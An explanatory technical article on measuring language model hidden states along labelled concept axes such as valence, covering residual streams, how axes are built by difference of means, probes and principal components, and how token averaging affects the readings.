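# Reading language model hidden states along labelled concept axes, layer by layer

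## What does it mean to measure a hidden state along a concept axis?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this in many layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or piece of a word. To find out what information hidden states contain, researchers often pick a direction in the space of all such lists and give it a human label, such as valence (how positive or negative something is). This labelled direction is called a concept axis. They then compute how far a given hidden state lies along the axis. Repeating the computation after each layer gives a curve from the first layer to the last.

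### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, describes a typical small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and a word like "sociologically" might split into "socio", "logical" and "ly". The model first replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training, then passes the vectors through 32 layers in turn.

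A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Write $h_l$ for the hidden state of one token after layer $l$. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its MLP block. The attention block brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens; in a model that generates text, only earlier tokens can contribute. This is how "bank" comes to carry a trace of "river" three words before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately, and Ma places much of a model's stored knowledge there. After the last layer, a final step turns the accumulated vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

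The running total is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this view of these networks. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer.

### Position, cosine and distance

Measuring a hidden state $h$ along an axis means computing its inner product with a unit vector $u$ (a vector of length one) that points along the axis. The inner product $u \cdot h$, also called the projection, is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. It gives the state's position on the axis.

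For example, in two dimensions, let the axis point along (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the unit vector is (3, 4)/5, or (0.6, 0.8). The state (2, 1) then has position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A perpendicular dropped from (2, 1) meets the axis at (1.2, 1.6), two units from the origin. If the axis points towards the label "good", the state lies two units towards good. Without the division by 5, the result would be 10, and it would change with the length of the vector chosen to represent the axis.

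Position is easy to confuse with two other quantities. The cosine between a state and an axis depends only on the angle between them, so the length of the state drops out. The distance between two states takes in every dimension, including all those that have nothing to do with the axis. Three states in the toy plane show how far the measures can come apart:

| State | Position on the axis | Cosine with the axis | Distance from (2, 1) |
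|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| (6, −2) | 2 | 0.32 | 5 |

Doubling a hidden state doubles its position along the axis but doesn't change its cosine with the axis. Projection discards everything at right angles to the axis, so the states (2, 1) and (6, −2) have the same position along the direction (3, 4) even though they are five units apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, projection keeps one number and discards the information in the other 4,095 dimensions.

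A position of zero means that the state is perpendicular to the axis, which is not the same as being neutral on the concept. If all of a model's hidden states share a large common component, every position shifts by the same amount, and only differences between positions are easy to interpret. The formula also returns a number for any direction, even a random one, so the calculation does not show that an axis's label is correct.

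### Directions and raw coordinates

The toy axis mixes the two coordinates in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. Concept axes in real models usually put some weight on a great many coordinates. Many researchers have gone further and treated the individual coordinates as arbitrary. Rotating the hidden states and axes together leaves every cosine, distance and position along an axis unchanged, so these measurements don't depend on which coordinates the model uses.

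De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested the assumption that coordinates are arbitrary in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), where "axes" means the raw coordinates. They took 12 models from six families and matched each coordinate of one model to the single best-correlated coordinate of another, then did the same after rotating one model's space at random. If coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. In nine of the 12 models, single coordinates also tracked human ratings of words for valence, arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) and dominance better than rotated ones did.

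De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that best aligned the coordinates with each target. The rotated coordinates matched both other models and linguistic features much better than the native coordinates did. They therefore call the native coordinates "partially canonical": a single coordinate captures more of the structure they looked for than a random direction would, but most of that structure is spread across coordinates. This is a good reason to keep measuring along directions.

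### From rating scales to hidden states

Psychologists were placing meanings on lines between opposites long before language models existed. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) had people rate a word such as FATHER on a set of seven-step scales (happy to sad, hard to soft, slow to fast), a method they called the semantic differential. It used the same geometry as modern concept axes. Each scale is a straight line through the origin of a "semantic space", each word is a point in that space, and projecting the point perpendicularly onto a line recovers the word's rating on that scale.

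In the first large analysis by Osgood and colleagues, 100 students rated 20 concepts, among them MOTHER, SIN, TORNADO and BOULDER, on 50 scales. The researchers used factor analysis, a technique for reducing many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and found three they could interpret: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak, large or small) and activity (fast or slow, active or passive). These accounted for almost half of the total variation in the ratings, and evaluation made up nearly 70 per cent of the variation that the factors captured. The choice of scales probably explains some of that dominance. To choose adjectives, the researchers had asked about 200 undergraduates for the first adjective that came to mind after each of 40 nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent answers were evaluative. Evaluation and activity are closely related to valence and arousal,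 which are now used as labels for axes in language models.

Osgood's points came from people's judgements, whereas word embeddings supplied points from text alone. An embedding method such as word2vec (2013) assigns each word one vector, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up close together if both often appear near "work" and "job", even if they never share a sentence. Subtracting the vector for one word from the vector for its opposite gives a direction. In the first half of 2018, three groups posted papers that projected other words onto such directions.

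*Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) addresses a weakness of plain distance between word vectors. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are, and a single distance cannot express both facts. When the two vectors are projected onto a line from "small" to "large" and another from "safe" to "dangerous", they can be close together on the first and far apart on the second. The sociologists Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used directions such as man minus woman and rich minus poor to study cultural associations. On their gender dimension, "nurse" and "nanny" fell towards one end and "engineer" and "lawyer" towards the other. They explain that each time "nurse" shares a context with words like "she" and "her", training moves its vector slightly towards the feminine pole. They also scaled all word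 vectors to the same length, so that a word's position along a dimension coincides with its cosine with that dimension.

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, used a larger set of axes, 732 built from pairs of antonyms, and scored words by cosine similarity. They acknowledged that projecting words onto an axis was not new. They wanted to study how meanings differ between communities. For example, "kill" can be much more positive among video-game players than in a news story. Since a word embedding has only one vector per word, they had to retrain the embedding on each community's texts to see the difference.

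Hidden states don't have that restriction, because the vector for "kill" after a few layers already depends on the sentence around it. Also in 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced "concept activation vectors" for image classifiers, which are directions in a layer that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar approach, which they called representation engineering, to large language models. They used directions for honesty and other concepts to monitor a model and to alter its output.

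*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) follows Osgood quite directly. It takes 360 words and 32 scales from a recent repeat of a classic semantic differential survey and builds a matching axis for each scale in the hidden states of Llama models. The axes overlapped heavily. If all 32 had been mutually perpendicular, any three components would have accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation among them. Instead, the first three accounted for more than 45 per cent in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33 per cent in one with 70 billion. So positions on two axes are seldom independent. In the toy plane, a state that moves one unit along (0.6, 0.8) also moves 0.6 units along the horizontal axis, whatever label that axis has.

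### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this takes for granted that a concept corresponds to a direction in the first place. Researchers call that assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used it in 2025 alone. It comes in two strengths, a distinction that Lee and colleagues credit to a 2024 essay by Smith. In the weak form, some of the concepts that a network uses are directions in its hidden states. In the strong form, all of them are. (The literature usually says "features" where this account says "concepts".)

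The strong form, taken literally, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week and the months of the year, which lie on circles in the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the softer wording "all or the vast majority", which a few circular features would not refute.

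The weak form, by contrast, claims so little that almost nothing could count against it, since a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and whether the model's later computation uses the concept or it is merely readable from the hidden state. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. Probes, simple models trained to predict a label from hidden states, could tell black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers kept the same hidden states but changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

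*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) separates several claims that are all called "linear", including that related word pairs differ by a constant offset and that a linear probe can decode a concept. Chris Olah of Anthropic has offered another reading, in which a network represents the presence of a concept by adding its vector and the intensity of the concept by the vector's length. Interpreting a position of 4 as more of a concept than a position of 2 relies on that claim about intensity. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both parts of Olah's account. Measuring along an axis requires only the weak form of the hypothesis, which must hold for the concept, model, layer and texts in question.

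### Movement over layers and movement over words

A trajectory plot has layers along the bottom and position on a concept axis up the side. Each line shows one text or the average of a group of texts. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, each step of the line equals the projection of that update onto the axis, as long as the axis stays fixed. For example, suppose a layer adds (−1, 2) to the toy state (2, 1), which has position 2. The new state is (1, 3), which has position 3. The projection of the update is (−3 + 8)/5 = 1, which equals the rise from 2 to 3. The same holds in 4,096 dimensions. If the researcher refits the axis at every layer, the equality fails, because the positions before and after the update are measured along different axes.

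Each token in a text has a hidden state at every layer, so we can track its position on a concept axis across tokens or across layers. Take the sentence "The guests were late but the dinner was wonderful" and a valence axis. If we read the hidden states at layer 20 from one word to the next, the position might fall at "late" and rise at "wonderful". If we instead follow the single token "wonderful" from layer 1 to layer 32, we see how successive layers revise its vector. Here, "trajectory" means this movement across layers.

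By the middle layers, attention has brought information from "late" and "dinner" into the state at "wonderful", so its curve depends on the words before it. The same word can follow different curves in different contexts, as Ma points out. But the plot's horizontal axis is still depth in the network, not position in the text, so a valence curve that climbs between layer 5 and layer 20 does not mean that the text ends more happily than it began.

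## How is a concept axis built and named?

Researchers usually build a concept axis by collecting examples that differ in the concept, running them through the model and computing a direction from their hidden states. They use different examples (single words, stories, two halves of one paragraph) and different computations, so two axes with the same label can point in quite different directions.

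### Subtracting opposites

The simplest recipe starts from pairs of opposite words. Kozlowski and Boutyline, whose Llama axes follow Osgood's rating scales, chose ten antonym pairs for each axis: good and bad, great and terrible, and so on. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. If $p_j$ and $n_j$ are the resulting vectors for the positive and the negative word of pair $j$, the axis is

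$$a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(p_j - n_j\right)$$

The subtraction cancels most of what "good" and "bad" have in common, including the wording of the prompts. Averaging over ten pairs then reduces the effect of anything specific to one pair, such as the fact that "great" can also mean large, which is unrelated to "terrible". Kozlowski and Boutyline took the vectors from layer 8 of the smaller Llama model and layer 40 of the larger one because preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure there.

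The average of the ten differences equals the average of the positive words minus the average of the negative words. So the antonym recipe is a special case of a more general one, the difference of means, which works just as well with whole texts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model itself write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion, 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. Within each story they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion may not be apparent before then. Writing $\bar h_e$ for the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

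$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The second term is the average over all the emotions. It determines what the far end of the axis means. The "happy" vector points away from the average emotion, so its opposite pole is a blend of everything else on the list, and sadness is only one part of that blend. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, subtracted the average of emotionally neutral texts instead. A "joy" vector of that kind also contains whatever separates emotional text from unemotional text in general, and a furious message could score on it for that reason alone. (Sun and colleagues remove this shared part in a later step, by subtracting the average of all their emotion vectors.)

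Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected positions along their vectors. To reduce this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis to the hidden states. This technique finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most of what remains, and so on. They kept the first components $p_1, \dots, p_k$, enough to account for 50 per cent of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

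$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i \cdot v_e)\, p_i$$

This step removes variation found among texts without emotion, on the reasoning that it can't be variation in emotion. That is reasonable, but the step won't remove a confound that appears only in emotional stories, and removing a component that neutral and emotional texts share may also remove part of the concept. In this case, the step smoothed out some fluctuation from token to token, and the qualitative findings held without it.

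The same subtraction works with a single named direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that when a politeness direction was removed from a happiness axis, the score for separating happy texts from others rose to 0.988 from 0.912, while the score for polite texts fell to 0.560 from 0.793. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A contrast inside one conversation

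Stories about joy and stories about grief also differ in plot, vocabulary and much else. One way to control for these differences is to take both sides of the contrast from the same text. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) does this to find a direction in Qwen3-8B for how likely the current approach is to succeed. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for expected future reward, and does not refer to valence.

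They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant must rewrite paragraphs according to a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant hits on the rule and from then on satisfies it at the first try. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the rule. If the assistant writes that it ate a sandwich, adds a dash and continues that it loved it, the words before the dash form one group and the words after it form the other. With $C$ for the set of conversations, the axis is

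$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{after}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{after}}} h_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|T^c_{\text{before}}|}\sum_{t \in T^c_{\text{before}}} h_t\right)$$

where $T^c_{\text{before}}$ and $T^c_{\text{after}}$ are the tokens on either side of the split.

Topic, style and conversation history are the same on both sides, so they don't affect the axis, but word order can, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. The axis separated the two groups very well for 25 rules not used to build it, but a direction that only tracked how late a token came might have done so too. Better evidence is that correct computer programs scored higher on the axis than corrupted versions of the same programs.

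### Fitting an axis to ratings or labels

A difference of means needs two groups. Ratings on a continuous scale call for regression. Sun and colleagues started from 27 emotion vectors, computed from a collection of 211,225 texts labelled by emotion, and had each model rate the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to +1. They then ran a principal component analysis on the vectors, so that each emotion $e$ had a short list of scores $z_e$, one per component, and looked for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

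$$\sum_{e}\left(z_e \cdot \beta - y_e\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where $y_e$ is the rating of emotion $e$, measured from the average rating. The first part is the prediction error. The second, with its adjustable strength $\lambda$, penalises large weights, and regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. The valence axis is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight.

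The first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, so the regression could add little. For arousal, no single component exceeded 0.54, but the weighted sum reached 0.87. Several adjustable weights can easily fit 27 points, though, so these figures mainly measure how well the procedure reproduced its own targets. Sun and colleagues also constructed the valence and arousal axes to be perpendicular, so the right angle between them is not a finding.

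The choice of rater also matters. When Sun and colleagues replaced the models' ratings with human ones, the new valence axis had a cosine above 0.90 with the old one at every layer. For arousal they reported only that the cosine stayed above 0.65, so the two axes could be almost 50 degrees apart.

For yes-or-no labels the usual tool is a logistic probe. It estimates the probability that a hidden state $h$ comes from a positive example as

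$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The vector $w$ then serves as the axis. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out, a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a probe uses every training example and can find a direction that separates the groups better.

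A probe can separate its training data well and still fail to pick out the concept in other text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic probe to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues, including some in which the character hides the emotion. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39 and 83 per cent, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in a large collection of ordinary documents contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

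### Naming an axis before or after finding it

In all these recipes, the researcher names the axis before building it. A researcher looking for valence, for example, picks examples to match. The name can then be shown to be wrong if the axis fails to separate new positive and negative texts. This test is not hard to pass when the new texts resemble the old ones. *A Shared Valence Axis* applied one recipe to 20 unrelated concepts, with nine stories per concept, and 17 of the resulting axes scored 0.95 or better on held-out stories.

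The other order is to find the direction first and then ask what it is. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, took neutral sentences together with rewrites that expressed various emotions, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, subtracted the overall mean and extracted principal components. No emotion label entered the calculation. Afterwards they looked at how the average positions of the emotions were ordered along each component in Llama 3.1 8B and proposed names:

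| Component | One end | Other end | Proposed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | "strongly resembles" valence |
| Second | fear, sadness | happy, surprise | "appears to reflect" dominance |
| Fourth | surprise, fear | happy, neutral | "may correspond to" arousal |

Happiness and fear lie at opposite ends of all three components, so that contrast doesn't help decide which name fits which component. The second component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness at the other, so it could be valence with the sign reversed. Sadness falls in the low-control group and surprise in the other, which supports the name "dominance", but the positions of two or three emotions are weak evidence. Reichman and colleagues rightly acknowledge that the matches are inexact and that many components mix several signals. They also found that the order of the emotions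 changed little from layer to layer, which shows that the components are stable but not that their names are right.

A name given to an axis after extraction is better supported if it passes a check against independent data. Sofroniew and colleagues also extracted components from their 171 emotion vectors and compared the positions of 45 emotions with human ratings from an earlier study. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the valence result in two open-weight models.

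The check has to be repeated for every new model, because the same procedure can produce an axis with a different meaning. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the first principal component of the nine averages as a valence axis. In Llama 3 8B, this axis separated positive from negative film-review sentences fairly well. In a network trained on recordings of brain activity, the same steps produced a component with joy and fear on the same side, which looks more like arousal. This component was nearly useless for telling pleasant from unpleasant, so Radwan replaced it with an axis fitted to valence labels.

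Principal components also depend on which examples the researcher chooses. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, had models answer questions in 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent up to national and global actors such as the president of the World Bank. They computed the axis by subtracting the average of the two lowest levels from the average of the two highest. In Qwen3-8B this axis had a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component of the 75 roles, and they conclude that social scale is the dominant dimension along which the model organises roles. But they had chosen roles spread evenly over social scale and given every role the same questions. A set of roles chosen to range from cheerful to gloomy might well have had a different first component. The middle level is more informative because they left it out when computing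 the axis. Its average position was 17.3, between 11.1 for the level below and 22.6 for the level above.

### Why a classifier and a difference of means disagree

Two researchers who use the same examples and the same label will often get different axes if one computes a difference of means and the other trains a classifier. A two-dimensional example is enough to show why.

In a two-dimensional example, the hidden states of positive and negative texts differ on average by 4 units horizontally and 0 vertically. Texts in both groups also vary in formality, which moves their hidden states along the diagonal (1, 1). Within each group, the states therefore spread more widely along that diagonal, with variance 9, than along the other diagonal, (1, −1), with variance 1. The difference of means points along (1, 0), which combines the two diagonals equally, since (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

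The best linear classifier for such data divides each part by the variance in its direction. This gives (1, 1)/9 + (1, −1), which points along (5, −4). The weight on the vertical coordinate is large even though the two groups don't differ there. The classifier uses the information about formality in that coordinate to subtract the effect of formality from the horizontal coordinate.

| | Difference of means | Classifier |
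|---|---|---|
| Unit vector | (1, 0) | (0.78, −0.62) |
| Texts on the correct side of the midpoint | 81% | 93% |
| Change in position when a state moves by (1, 1) | 1 | 0.16 |

The two axes have a cosine of 0.78. They coincide when formality moves states at right angles to the concept, or when the texts don't vary in formality. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, between the direction in which a concept shifts hidden states and the direction perpendicular to the boundary that best separates them.

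Marks and Tegmark described the problem for language models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where the concept was whether a statement is true. The corrected axis is $\Sigma^{-1} d$, where $d$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the states within each group vary in every direction. They proved that logistic regression finds the same direction if both groups have the same covariance and there is unlimited data. They used the correction only on texts of the same kind as the training texts and kept the plain difference $d$ for other texts. In the toy example, if new texts varied along the vertical coordinate for a reason unrelated to formality, the weight of −0.62 would add error instead of removing it.

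How far apart the axes are in real models depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two estimators on a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine over layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. One public project built a direction for considerate behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters, and reports a cosine of 0.738 between its logistic direction and the difference of means. The two directions are thus 42 degrees apart, but much closer than two random directions in that space, which would have a cosine of around 0.01.

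Estimation error widens the gap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal component of the hidden states:

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{s_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $c_i$ is the covariance between the label and the states' positions along component $i$, $s_i^2$ is the variance along that component, and $n$ is the number of examples. In a finite sample, every component has some accidental covariance with the label. With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), dividing by a very small variance can turn that covariance into a huge weight. With a very large penalty, the denominators become nearly equal, so the weights are nearly proportional to the covariances. For a label with only two values, these weights point along the difference of means, so increasing $\lambda$ moves the axis from the unpenalized solution toward that direction.

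Emneby and colleagues tried this on the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The fit without a penalty had a much smaller prediction error on those names than a strongly penalised one (0.067 against 0.25), but the hidden states hardly vary along its axis.

Building an axis separately from each half of the examples shows how much it depends on the particular examples used. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeated this test 20 times for each case. For English text in one small model, agreement between the two halves was 0.858 using a difference of means and 0.516 using the weights of a logistic probe, where 1 would mean identical directions. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method found a direction that was consistent across the two halves. The test takes very little compute, and any axis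 should pass it before being labelled.

### Which inner product?

After building the axis, researchers must choose how to measure positions on it. Jiang and colleagues compute the cosine between the value axis and each token's hidden state and average over the tokens, so that tokens with unusually long vectors count no more than others. Sun and colleagues use the plain inner product but first subtract the mean hidden state, so that a position of zero corresponds to an average state.

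A third option is the whitened inner product, $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$, which divides each direction's contribution by its variance. The toy example already used it, because projecting a state $h$ onto the classifier's axis gives $(\Sigma^{-1}d)\cdot h$, which equals the whitened inner product of $h$ with the difference of means $d$, up to a constant factor. Choosing between a classifier and a difference of means is therefore largely a choice of inner product.

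That argument uses the covariance of the hidden states. In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed a matrix derived instead from the unembedding, the table of vectors a model uses to turn its last hidden state into a probability for each token. They argued that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular under the resulting "causal" inner product. If so, whitening with this matrix should make concept directions easier to compare.

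Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this by carrying concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four pairs of languages. Aligning the languages after whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, which is about chance. Control matrices with the same variances as the real one but random directions did so in 51.0 per cent. Any small effect of whitening came from evening out the variances (spectral regularisation), and the particular directions in the unembedding contributed nothing measurable. This removes one reason to expect the unembedding matrix to help, but it doesn't settle which inner product is best for reading a position within one language, because the experiment tested transfer between languages.

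### Social complexity, a label with several parts

Valence is a convenient concept because people largely agree on what is positive and what is negative. Many labels are less clear. Take social complexity, the degree to which a situation involves several people, their relations and their beliefs about one another. There appears to be no published axis of that name, and the example here is constructed. The label covers at least four things:

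- the number of people involved;
- the relations between them, such as kinship, rank or rivalry;
- nested beliefs, as when Ines thinks that Omar knows she is leaving;
- the norms that apply, such as who may speak first in a courtroom.

These can come apart. A platform with forty waiting passengers has many people and almost nothing else, whereas Ines and Omar are only two.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that each facet $k$ moves hidden states along its own direction $d_k$, by an amount proportional to how much of it a text contains. The difference of means is then

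$$a = \sum_k \left(\bar x_k^{+} - \bar x_k^{-}\right) d_k$$

where $\bar x_k^{+}$ and $\bar x_k^{-}$ are the average amounts of facet $k$ in the complex and the simple examples. The axis is a mixture of the facets, and the example set fixes the proportions. The table compares three possible sets, with invented amounts and with facet directions that are perpendicular and of length one. The platform sentence contains (4, 0, 0, 0) of the four facets, in the order of the list, and the sentence about Ines and Omar contains (1, 1, 2, 0).

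| Complex minus simple examples | Difference in the four facets | Position of the platform | Position of Ines and Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds minus people alone | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Two people guessing each other's thoughts minus the same two doing chores | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 0 | 2.2 |
| Weddings, trials and feuds minus solitary tasks | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The first axis ranks the platform as more complex than Ines and Omar, the second reverses that order, and the third ranks them equally. All three sets are reasonable examples of social complexity, but the first two axes have a cosine of only 0.08.

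Directions built from different sets of real examples can differ just as much. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built difference-of-means directions for the same target from two sets of examples. The cosine between the two directions was 0.80 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.26 in a smaller Gemma model and −0.01 in a Qwen model.

The published axis closest to social complexity is probably the granularity axis, but it measures the scale at which a role operates. A central bank governor setting interest rates ranks high on it and a worried parent ranks low, even if the parent is in a custody dispute among three families who all misread each other.

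A composite label therefore needs a written definition before anyone collects examples. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) defined ambition, investigation, democracy and envy each by a set of features. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new sentences from each, one with the concept and one without. They then used a second prompt to relabel every sentence according to the definition, refining the prompt until its labels agreed with human labels more than 90 per cent of the time. They kept only the pairs whose sentences received opposite labels. The ambition set has 11,854 examples.

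For social complexity, the definition would have to state how much each facet counts. One option is to require that complex examples be high on all four facets and simple examples low on all four, with topic and length matched. Another is to build a separate axis for each facet and report four positions. Separate axes take more work, but they would show that the platform and the conversation between Ines and Omar are complex in different ways, even though both score 2 on the combined axis.

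Templates will be harder to match for this facet than for ambition. English usually expresses a nested belief with a nested clause ("Ines thinks that Omar knows that..."), so texts with more of this facet tend to have more complicated grammar, and an axis built from such pairs may partly measure syntax.

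## What happens when hidden states are averaged over a text?

A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states after every layer, but a trajectory plot has only one value per layer. Researchers therefore pool the hidden states at each layer into one vector, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last one. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, for example, Choi and Weber (2026) averaged over all tokens at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B.

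### The position of an average

Projection is linear, so it makes no difference whether one averages first or projects first. For a text of $n$ tokens and an axis with unit vector $u$,

$$u \cdot \bar h = u \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u \cdot h_t$$

The average state's position on an axis is the average of the tokens' positions, so on a fixed axis, each step of an averaged trajectory is the average of the individual tokens' steps. This isn't true of cosines, because computing each one requires dividing by the length of a state.

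Averaging discards the spread and order of the tokens' positions along the axis. Four tokens at +2, +2, −2 and −2 have an average of 0, and so do four tokens at 0. On a valence axis, the first text might be a compliment followed by an insult, and the second a bus timetable. Averaging also shrinks a strong signal in a few tokens. One token at +10 among 99 at 0 gives an average of only 0.1. If the average rises by 1 between two layers, every token may have moved by 1, or a tenth of them may have moved by 10 while the rest did not move. Plotting the spread of the tokens' positions alongside the average would distinguish these cases.

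### What each token's state can contain

Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "The guests were late but the dinner was wonderful", the hidden state at "late" would therefore be the same at every layer if "wonderful" were replaced with "inedible". An average over the sentence includes several such states, which contain no information about the dinner.

Only the last token's state can contain information from the whole text. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear classifiers predicted task labels from the state at a single token. At layer 23, their accuracy was between 47 and 57 per cent at the thirtieth token from the end, and between 82 and 90 per cent at the last token.

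The last token of a text is often a full stop or a line break, and its hidden state may reflect that more than the text's content. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason why averaged states worked better than last-token states for building directions that represent a language. Almost every token in a French text is evidence that the text is French, so averaging dilutes that evidence very little.

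A compromise is to average from a chosen token onwards, as Sofroniew and colleagues did from the 50th token of their emotion stories. This only works for texts that are long enough, and the researcher has to guess where the relevant information starts.

When two prompts differ only in their last token, averaging is pointless. Suppose a researcher contrasts a claim followed by "yes" with the same claim followed by "no". All the states before the last token are identical, so they cancel, and for prompts of $L$ tokens

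$$\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} = \frac{1}{L}\left(h_L^{+} - h_L^{-}\right)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms this on 5,030 claims, where the cosine between the averaged difference and the last-token difference was 0.99999. Dividing by $L$ does some harm, because it shrinks the differences for long claims. In one dataset, a difference-of-means probe labelled 66 per cent of the claims as true with averaging, compared with 55 per cent with the last token.

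### Averages and last tokens compared

Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated their analysis of rating scales using the last token's hidden state instead of the average and found consistent results. Each prompt was about a sentence long and concerned a single word, so averaging could lose little information.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used longer texts, with reviews of up to 120 words for sentiment and answers to questions for truthfulness. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen positive text lies further along the axis than a randomly chosen negative one, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

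| Concept | Model | Last token | Average | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

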